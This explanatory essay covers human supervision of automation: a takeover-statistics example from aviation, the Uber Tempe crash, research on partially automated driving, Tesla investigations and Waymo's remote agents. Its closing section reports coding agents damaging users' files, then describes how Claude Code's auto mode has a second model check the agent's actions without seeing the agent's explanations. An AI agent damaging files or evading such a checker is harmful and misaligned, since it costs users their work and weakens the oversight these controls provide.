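The accident rate depends on both how often crews have to rescue the aircraft and how often they fail. Suppose that on an older aircraft the crew must deal with a dangerous problem by hand on one flight in 1,000 and, being well practised, mishandles one such problem in 1,000. That makes one crash per million flights. Now suppose that automation reduces these problems to one flight in 100,000, but that crews, who now rarely practise, mishandle one in 100. That makes one crash per ten million flights. In this invented example, the aircraft is ten times safer even though its crews are ten times worse at taking over. A good safety record therefore shows that the whole system works, but it is weak evidence of how well a crew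 will do when the automation stops.

It also affects what people learn from near misses. The airline, Airbus and the authorities knew about iced probes before the accident. According to the BEA, they concentrated on better probes and did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. Air France had modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. Better probes are well worth having because they make takeovers rarer, but they don't help a crew that still has to take over.

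Designers can't expect an AI agent to match aviation's safety record if they copy only the monitoring. If the file-server agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of 50, and the administrator watching it misses a quarter of those mistakes, one job in 200 will go badly wrong.

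## People watching a car that drives itself: the Tempe crash and partial automation

The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds between losing the autopilot and the start of the long stall warning. Someone supervising a car in city traffic may have two or three seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the car and take over in an emergency. She was on the loop, with full authority over the car, and could have taken control immediately by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob.

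The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and video of the operator.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

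| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and between predicting no movement and movement along the next lane | Looking down |
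| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classes her as a bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; a one-second pause begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown is due to begin | Looking at the road |
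| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It based predictions on an object's class and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Herzberg's class kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept her in one class long enough to predict a path, the prediction was wrong because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered people doing so.

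When the software detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard and the operator was meant to take over, but nothing told her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

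Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before the impact.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car would have missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a standard Volvo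 of the same model on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

### A monitor with little help

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the console. Her phone was streaming a television show there, according to the NTSB. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that connected her to the software, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

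If the driver had been watching the road, she would probably have had enough time to react. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake. The two-second figure allows for a bend in the road, which the car left 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. That figure is probably a little low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at full speed. At the braking rate police calculated for that road, the car needed about 73 feet to stop, so a driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds after the bend before braking.

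The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. This ranking emphasizes the operator, who made the last mistake, even though Uber's design depended on her monitoring without error.

Uber required the operator to watch both the road and the software, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on the tablet. In an emergency, it expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. She had no warning that the software had spent four seconds tracking an object it could not identify. Even an attentive operator might have seen Herzberg and waited for the car to slow down, as it normally did for obstacles. Dekker and Woods described the same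 dilemma for air traffic controllers, but here the operator had only a few seconds to decide.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to a clear alert. A similar alert when the radar first detected Herzberg might have been early enough for her to respond, but operators would soon learn to ignore the alerts if the car sounded one for every object it could not identify.

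The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Her experience gave her reasons to trust the car. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Over 18 months, Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software driving, and the test car had struck something in only two of them.

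But the show had been streaming for about three minutes when the car entered the public road, so the operator's inattention was not the gradual decline seen in Mackworth's clock experiments. People who decide in advance that a task doesn't need their full attention may require different countermeasures from those who try to pay attention and fail.

### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record events. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. The company said this allowed it to run more test cars. The change came about five months before the crash, while the Tempe operator was still training to be the second person.

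A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg and would almost certainly have noticed that the operator kept looking at a phone. Working alone also gave the operator a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet herself.

Uber could have found the problem in its own recordings, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors seldom looked at the footage, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the Tempe operator, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

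When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent reports to their supervisors. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency brakes on, removed the one-second pause, stopped discarding an object's earlier positions and limited test speeds to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. With these technical changes, someone's life depends less often on the operator's attention.

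### Ordinary drivers who must keep watching

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the person does all the driving. At level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3 the car monitors the road, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4 the car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

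A level 2 driver is on the loop, while level 3 puts the driver on call. Uber was aiming for level 4, as in driverless taxis that call a remote person for help. But its software was unfinished, so the operator had to watch as constantly as a level 2 driver.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies comparing level 2 driving with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

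| Outcome | Independent samples | With partial automation | Size | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | About the same | 0.04 | No |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | More | 0.51 | Yes |
| Other activities, all studies | 10 | More | 0.28 | Yes |
| Other activities, simulators | 3 | More | 0.76 | Yes |
| Other activities, real roads | 7 | Slightly more | 0.11 | No |

The workload result combines measures that partly disagree. Drivers tended to rate their workload as lower with automation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). Physiological measures such as heart rate showed no difference. Behavioural tests, nearly all of which timed responses to a signal that appeared every few seconds, suggested slightly more work with automation. Slow responses can mean that a driver is busy, but Vasta and Biondi note that they can also mean the driver has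 too little to do.

In studies that gave drivers a second task during both manual and automated driving, the drivers rated manual driving as clearly more work. Without a second task, the ratings did not differ. Perhaps automation frees some capacity that drivers notice only when they have another use for it.

The firmest finding is that drivers looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel. Some of those glances were probably useful, since the panel shows what the automation is doing, but drivers also looked more at other places away from the road. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in the results on glances. For workload and other activities, however, the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies with null results were never published.

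The increase in other activities comes mainly from three simulator samples. People in a simulator cannot hurt anybody, so they may feel freer to pick up a phone. Results from the individual road studies are mixed. In one, only the first of two groups of drivers did more visual and manual tasks with automation. Another study collected data for four weeks and found more phone handling only in its second part.

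Experience may explain part of this disagreement. In one road study, only drivers used to automation reported a lower workload with it, and in another, experienced users did more unrelated tasks when the automation was on. If this pattern is general, short experiments with first-time users underestimate how much owners will look away after a year. But the evidence comes from small groups, and drivers who buy such a car may differ from those who don't.

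### What drivers do with freed attention

An older review helps to explain why results about awareness conflict. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. In what they called highly automated driving, the car controls both steering and speed. Average self-rated workload was 43.5% of the maximum for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% in highly automated driving.

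This large drop seems to contradict Vasta and Biondi's finding of no difference. But the earlier review's highly automated category included cars whose drivers were free to stop watching, and its workload figures came from questionnaires, mostly after simulator drives. Constant watching may use up much of the effort drivers save by not steering, though the two reviews differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

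Awareness rose with automation in some of the experiments and fell in others. Twelve people told to look for objects spotted 47% of them in an automated military convoy, compared with 39% when they drove themselves. In a simulator study with only six participants, people who had visual tasks to do during automated driving noticed 63% of the sheep, police cars and similar objects that appeared beside the road, compared with 77% in manual driving. De Winter and colleagues concluded that automation improves awareness if drivers use their freed attention to look around, and reduces it if they use it for something else. This fits Endsley and Kaber's experiment, in which people understood the screen better when the computer helped to choose.

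Without instructions to watch the road, many people in automated cars do something else. Eight of 30 people fell asleep while riding in a real automated car on a test track, even though the experimenters had warned them that its steering might fail. On another test track, 10 of 12 people in a highly automated car reached into a rear compartment and six texted or emailed, whereas only one or two of 12 did such things with adaptive cruise control. The drives in the highly automated car were about twice as long, which gave people more time to get bored.

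### How long a takeover takes

De Winter and colleagues also collected response times to sudden events. The table shows averages in seconds from four studies, and the first two rows come from the same study. The first three rows are for automated steering and speed, and the last two are for adaptive cruise control.

| Event | Manual driving | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard as the speed control fails | 0.85 | 1.60 |
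| Animal runs onto the road | 0.94 | 1.51 |
| Distracted driver must respond; automated car gives a warning | 1.85 | 2.37 |
| Another car cuts in | 1.34 | 3.21 |
| Car ahead shows its brake lights | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the experimenters started timing at different points. For the first two events, they started at the driver's first glance towards the hazard, so those times leave out any delay before it. Within each row, automation added between about half a second and two seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels 66 feet in a second.

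The same review includes exceptions, such as several experiments in which drivers using automation responded as fast as manual drivers. Warning time made a large difference. When an automated car's steering and speed control failed two seconds before a curve, and the alarm came only then, none of five drivers kept it on the road. In another simulator, inattentive drivers given five or seven seconds' warning avoided a stationary obstacle. Those with five seconds checked their mirrors less and were more likely to brake than to steer around it.

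In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues examined 129 studies and report that drivers took longer on average to take over when they were holding a device, doing a visual task, had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment, or received only a visual request or none at all. Sounds and vibrations worked better, as one would expect when drivers are looking elsewhere. Age had no consistent effect.

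Takeovers were also faster in urgent situations, so a short time does not always mean a good takeover. A driver with only two seconds must act in that time, whether or not she understands what is happening. Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers with more time generally took over more slowly but performed better. A designer who rewards the fastest response may therefore encourage drivers to grab the wheel before checking the next lane for a lorry.

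Average takeover times also don't show how slowly the drivers most at risk respond. Zhang and colleagues found that individual times varied more when the average was longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants took much longer than average and that collisions occur among these outliers. When the wheel of the automated car on the test track suddenly turned by itself, the median response took about a second, but some people needed more than five, especially after an hour of driving. If a warning comes only the average takeover time before a hazard, it will be too late for a large share of drivers.

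Experiments can overstate how ready people are to respond on the road, because few drivers get to practice just before a real emergency. In one study that repeated an emergency, 16 of 44 participants responded the first time and 36 the second.

### Making drivers pay attention

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive while using level 2 automation in several ways. The oldest is a torque sensor in the steering, which detects the small turning force of a hand on the wheel. The sensor cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road or reading a message on a phone in the other hand, and a weight on the wheel can produce the same force as a hand.

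A camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes checks something closer to attention, but drivers can defeat cameras too. *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a 2026 Vietnamese news report from Soha, describes Tesla owners who covered the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wore sunglasses to confuse it.

The car then has to respond to what it detects. It can escalate its alerts, for example by first showing a message, then adding a sound and finally slowing down. It can also lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore the alerts, so that they can't use the automation for a time. Alerts can bring back a driver whose mind has wandered, but a lockout is better suited to someone who has decided not to watch, because they stand to lose the automation if they don't.

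The wording of an alert also matters. According to Soha, some Teslas have displayed a message saying that they had detected drowsiness and that the driver should stay focused with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable level 2 system. US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that tired drivers might read this as advice to switch the system on. Tired drivers may steer better with the system's help, but they are also less able to supervise it.

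### Tesla's recall and the later investigations

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to improve how its Autopilot system kept drivers attentive. The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend a driver's use of automated steering after repeated inattention. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, after crashes involving updated cars.

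Later investigations have focused on Full Self-Driving, which also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes. In October 2024 the NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another investigation, into 2.88 million cars, after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reproduces a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that the regulator was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries.

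In March 2026 the NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the agency knew of nine crashes by then, one of them fatal. The agency is examining whether the system detects when glare or dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver appropriately. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports another investigation, which began in June after a car hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told police that he was using driver assistance.

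In September Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on drivers who sleep at the wheel. According to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, he cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. On 13 October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

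These cases show that the safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often. Millions of cars have the system, people also fall asleep in ordinary cars, and the known cases include only sleeping drivers whom someone filmed. The red-light and visibility investigations mainly concern what the car does, so they provide little evidence about whether the 2023 recall made drivers more attentive, but they do identify the kinds of mistake an attentive driver would have to catch.

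### Looking at the road and understanding the car

A system that makes drivers look at the road would probably have helped in Tempe. Herzberg was in plain view, and anyone who saw her would have known what to do. For hazards like this, getting drivers to look at the road brings most of the benefit, provided they look early enough. The operator looked back at the road about a second before impact and turned the wheel only just before the car hit Herzberg.

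A car that is about to run a red light is a harder problem, because the driver can see the light and still believe the car will stop. At 45 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 0.3 g, has to start about 226 feet before the line. In an emergency stop at 0.8 g, it can start as late as 85 feet before. A driver who trusts the car has no reason for concern until it passes the first point without slowing. She then has about two seconds to notice, decide the car has made a mistake and brake. The distracted drivers in the table above needed 2.4 seconds on average, even with a warning.

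Forcing the driver to pay attention therefore lets her perceive the light, the first level of situation awareness, but not necessarily anticipate what the car will do, the third level. To anticipate that, she needs information about the automation as well as the road. De Winter and colleagues cite two studies indicating that a continuous display of what adaptive cruise control is doing could improve drivers' awareness. Such a display could show well before the 226-foot point whether the car has detected the red light and plans to stop. If the car mistook the red light for green and displayed its plan to continue without indicating any uncertainty, the display would help only if the driver compared it with the light itself.

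Participants in the convoy experiment saw more because they had something to look for, which suggests another approach. A driver who has to report hazards might notice more than one who only has to keep her eyes forward, but Uber's tablet shows that the reporting must not draw her eyes away from the road. Researchers have also proposed a readiness test, in which drivers show they are alert before they take back control. This suits a planned handover at the end of a motorway better than an emergency.

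None of these studies measured whether alerts that redirect a driver's gaze also improve her understanding. An experimenter could test this with SAGAT, Endsley's freeze-and-question method. Drivers would use a level 2 system in a simulator, half with gaze alerts and half without. At each freeze, they would say where the nearest cars were, what the automation had detected and whether it would stop at the next light. If the alerts improved only the answers about nearby cars, they would have helped drivers watch the road but not supervise the automation.

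## Driverless taxis that call a remote person

The Tempe test operator had to watch a car that rarely needed her to intervene. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, has eliminated that job. Its taxis carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel or monitoring the drive remotely. Waymo uses an on-call design, in which the software sends a question to a remote employee when it has low confidence about a scene. The employee answers and then moves on to another car.

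Much of what the public knows about these employees comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. The replies, from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and others, describe how each company intends its system to work. The companies had an interest in making the remote role look small, so incidents are a useful check on their replies.

### One request, from question to answer

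Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern that could mark a lane shift or a closure. The software sends a request to an available employee, whom Waymo calls an agent, certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind both to see how the scene developed. The agent then answers the question, for instance by indicating which lane is closed, or proposes a path around the obstacle.

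The car checks the remote agent's suggestion against its own sensors and can follow, delay or reject it. In one Waymo demonstration, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. After the request is handled, the agent returns to a pool and waits for the next one, probably from a different car.

In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that remote agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a request, including the time they need to look and think. The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo reported that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

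The agent's authority therefore varies from one request to the next. She is in the loop for a decision if the car stands still until she answers, but has no effect on it if the car resolves the situation without her. May Mobility, a smaller company, uses its remote staff partly in this way, to approve manoeuvres outside a car's pre-approved behaviour.

### Advice and remote driving

Delays matter a great deal in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes the car over a network. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If someone abroad were driving, the picture would reach her a quarter of a second late, and her command would take just as long to reach the car. At 45 mph, a car travels 33 feet in that half-second, not counting her reaction time. The same delay hardly matters when an agent is telling a stationary car which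 lane is closed.

Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving. Its specially trained staff can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move slowly onto the shoulder, at 2 mph, but they had not done so outside training. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also have staff who drive cars remotely.

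In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that Waymo's agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. He has a point, because an agent who tells a waiting car that the road is clear has made a decision a driver would normally make, even if software steers the car.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars will have been parked or charging. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

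| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | Up to 333 | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Usually 100 to 140, up to 500 | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |

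*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often remote staff help. Waymo treated this figure and its official staffing ratio as trade secrets. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents are busy all day or mostly idle.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using staff abroad, because their connection is a tenth of a second slower and they need only a driving licence from the country where they work. The delay is a weak objection, since an agent takes seconds to understand the scene. The licence is a stronger objection, because an agent's main task is to interpret American roads, although Waymo does train its overseas staff in the road rules where its cars drive.

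### What the design gains and what it needs

Nobody has to stay alert through an uneventful drive, so the design avoids the monitoring task that people do worst. It also partly solves Bainbridge's problem that operators who seldom intervene get little practice. An agent who serves a whole fleet may see more odd traffic-cone layouts in a month than a driver sees in years. She doesn't get the same practice with emergencies, because they are rare even across the fleet. Waymo reserves the more complex emergencies for a senior team in the United States.

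In return, the car has to detect when it cannot interpret a scene, and it needs a safe state to wait in. The agent who answers has only seconds to understand a situation she has never seen before. Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early to get a feel for the process, but the agent has only the video and the question sent by the car.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so the law required drivers to wait. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus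 with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles the month before because of earlier incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. In the January incident, the car stopped but drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer.

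Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject some bad advice, such as a proposed path in which it detects a cyclist. But the Austin car had sent a query about the signals because its reading of them was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered incorrectly. The question may have contributed, since a yes-or-no question about signals does not prompt anyone to look for children. Waymo also measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to be quick. For a question like this one, waiting too long would delay the car by a minute, but going too early could kill a child, so it would make sense for the car to stay put until a second agent independently agreed.

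### Hundreds of cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote human agent before proceeding. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

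Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it manually. Emergency workers moved two of the cars.

A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. A blackout, flood or big event can cause hundreds of cars to request the same help at once. Suppose 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. They can keep up with 120 requests a minute, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes.

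The cars also had no good place to wait. Waymo's are supposed to pull over if they lose their connection, but here the connection evidently worked and the answers were slow. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE level 3 rather than level 4. On that view, it still depends on a person to resolve the problem. Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so answering requests one car at a time might not have cleared the jam.

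Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. Zoox reduces the number of taxis available when its remote staff are too busy. Limiting demand in these ways seems sensible because a company can do it faster than it can find more staff.

### Construction zones and the California freeway ban

Cars that call for help too rarely are more dangerous than cars that call too often, because a remote person may not find out that anything is wrong. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cases were in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones closing a lane.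 The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

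Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block the car with their cruisers.

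On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Its taxis kept running on city streets.

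It is not publicly known whether any of these cars consulted remote staff. Waymo mentions no request before any of the spring entries in its recall report, and the DMV mentions none in its statements about November. The stated cause suggests that at least some cars never sent a request, since the software would not request help with a construction zone it had not recognised. The recall also gave remote staff more ability to help after a car has entered a zone, which suggests that they could do too little before the recall. This change may get a car out sooner, but it does not stop the car from getting near workers in the first place.

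In several of these cases, somebody nearby noticed the problem before the software detected it. When a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in August 2025, police escorted stranded drivers the wrong way along the freeway, back to an exit. A Waymo with a passenger at first tried to keep going, and an officer eventually drove it out (The Almanac, *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire*, 2025). An on-call design also needs a fast way for passengers and police to summon the remote person, because otherwise the call depends on the software detecting its own error.

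### A safety monitor in the car

Other services keep a person in the car. Motional typically does, according to Markey's office. Tesla told Markey that its Austin service had been fully autonomous since June 2025, but eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported late that year that Tesla's robotaxis still used human drivers. Waymo has gone back to having specialists behind the wheel on freeways, where it continues testing.

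| Situation | Remote person on call | Monitor in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful drive | Does not have to watch | Has to stay alert with little to do |
| Car is unsure and asks | Can help within seconds, if free | Can help at once |
| Many cars are unsure together | Requests queue | Each car has its own person |
| Car misjudges a scene without asking | May not know | Can step in, if watching |
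| Someone runs into the road | Too late to help | Might brake in time, if watching |

The last row describes a recent case in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a child, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

A monitor in the car is therefore the better safeguard against the construction-zone failures, but only while that person is paying attention, which the operator in Tempe was not doing. Crash rates would not easily show whether a monitor in the car or a remote person is safer, because companies tend to use monitors when their software is new or, as on Waymo's freeways, after it has failed. It would be reasonable for a company to keep a monitor in the car on each new type of road until it can show that the car reliably asks for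 help there.

### What a low crash rate shows about the remote role

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

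These results are evidence that the service is not generally more dangerous than human driving. But like the safety record of airliners, they describe the whole system, so they do not show how much the remote staff contribute or how often those staff are wrong. The injury figures do not include the school bus incident, the blackout jams or the November freeway incidents, because nobody was hurt.

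Even frequent mistakes could be hard to see in the crash rate. Suppose agents answered 10,000 requests a week and got one in 100 wrong, and one in 1,000 of those wrong answers led to a crash. There would be 100 wrong answers a week but only one crash every ten weeks, or about one every 40 million miles at Waymo's mileage in early 2026.

An independent audit in 2025 found that Waymo's remote programme followed the industry's best practice, but Waymo's summary of the audit gives no error rate. To judge the remote role, a regulator would need to know how often cars request help, how long the slowest answers take and what share of answers are wrong. It would also need to know how many times a car should have requested help but did not. Request logs don't record these cases, so someone would have to look for them in recordings of drives without requests.

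## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Waymo's remote staff get a question only when a car is unsure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a developer's own computer, and until August 2026 most of its users started with almost the opposite arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default the agent asked for approval before every file change and every command, however sure it was. The user could also approve an action and tell the agent not to ask again about similar ones.

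This default kept users in the loop for nearly everything that mattered, so they could not start a large job and leave it unattended. Many found ways around it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

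*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

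### A second model as the approver

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. A later release extended this default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though administrators can choose another mode.

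According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system allows actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and undo with version control. Most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the second model, the checker. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools have returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the checker to a bad decision, a risk that remains when a human approver reads them.

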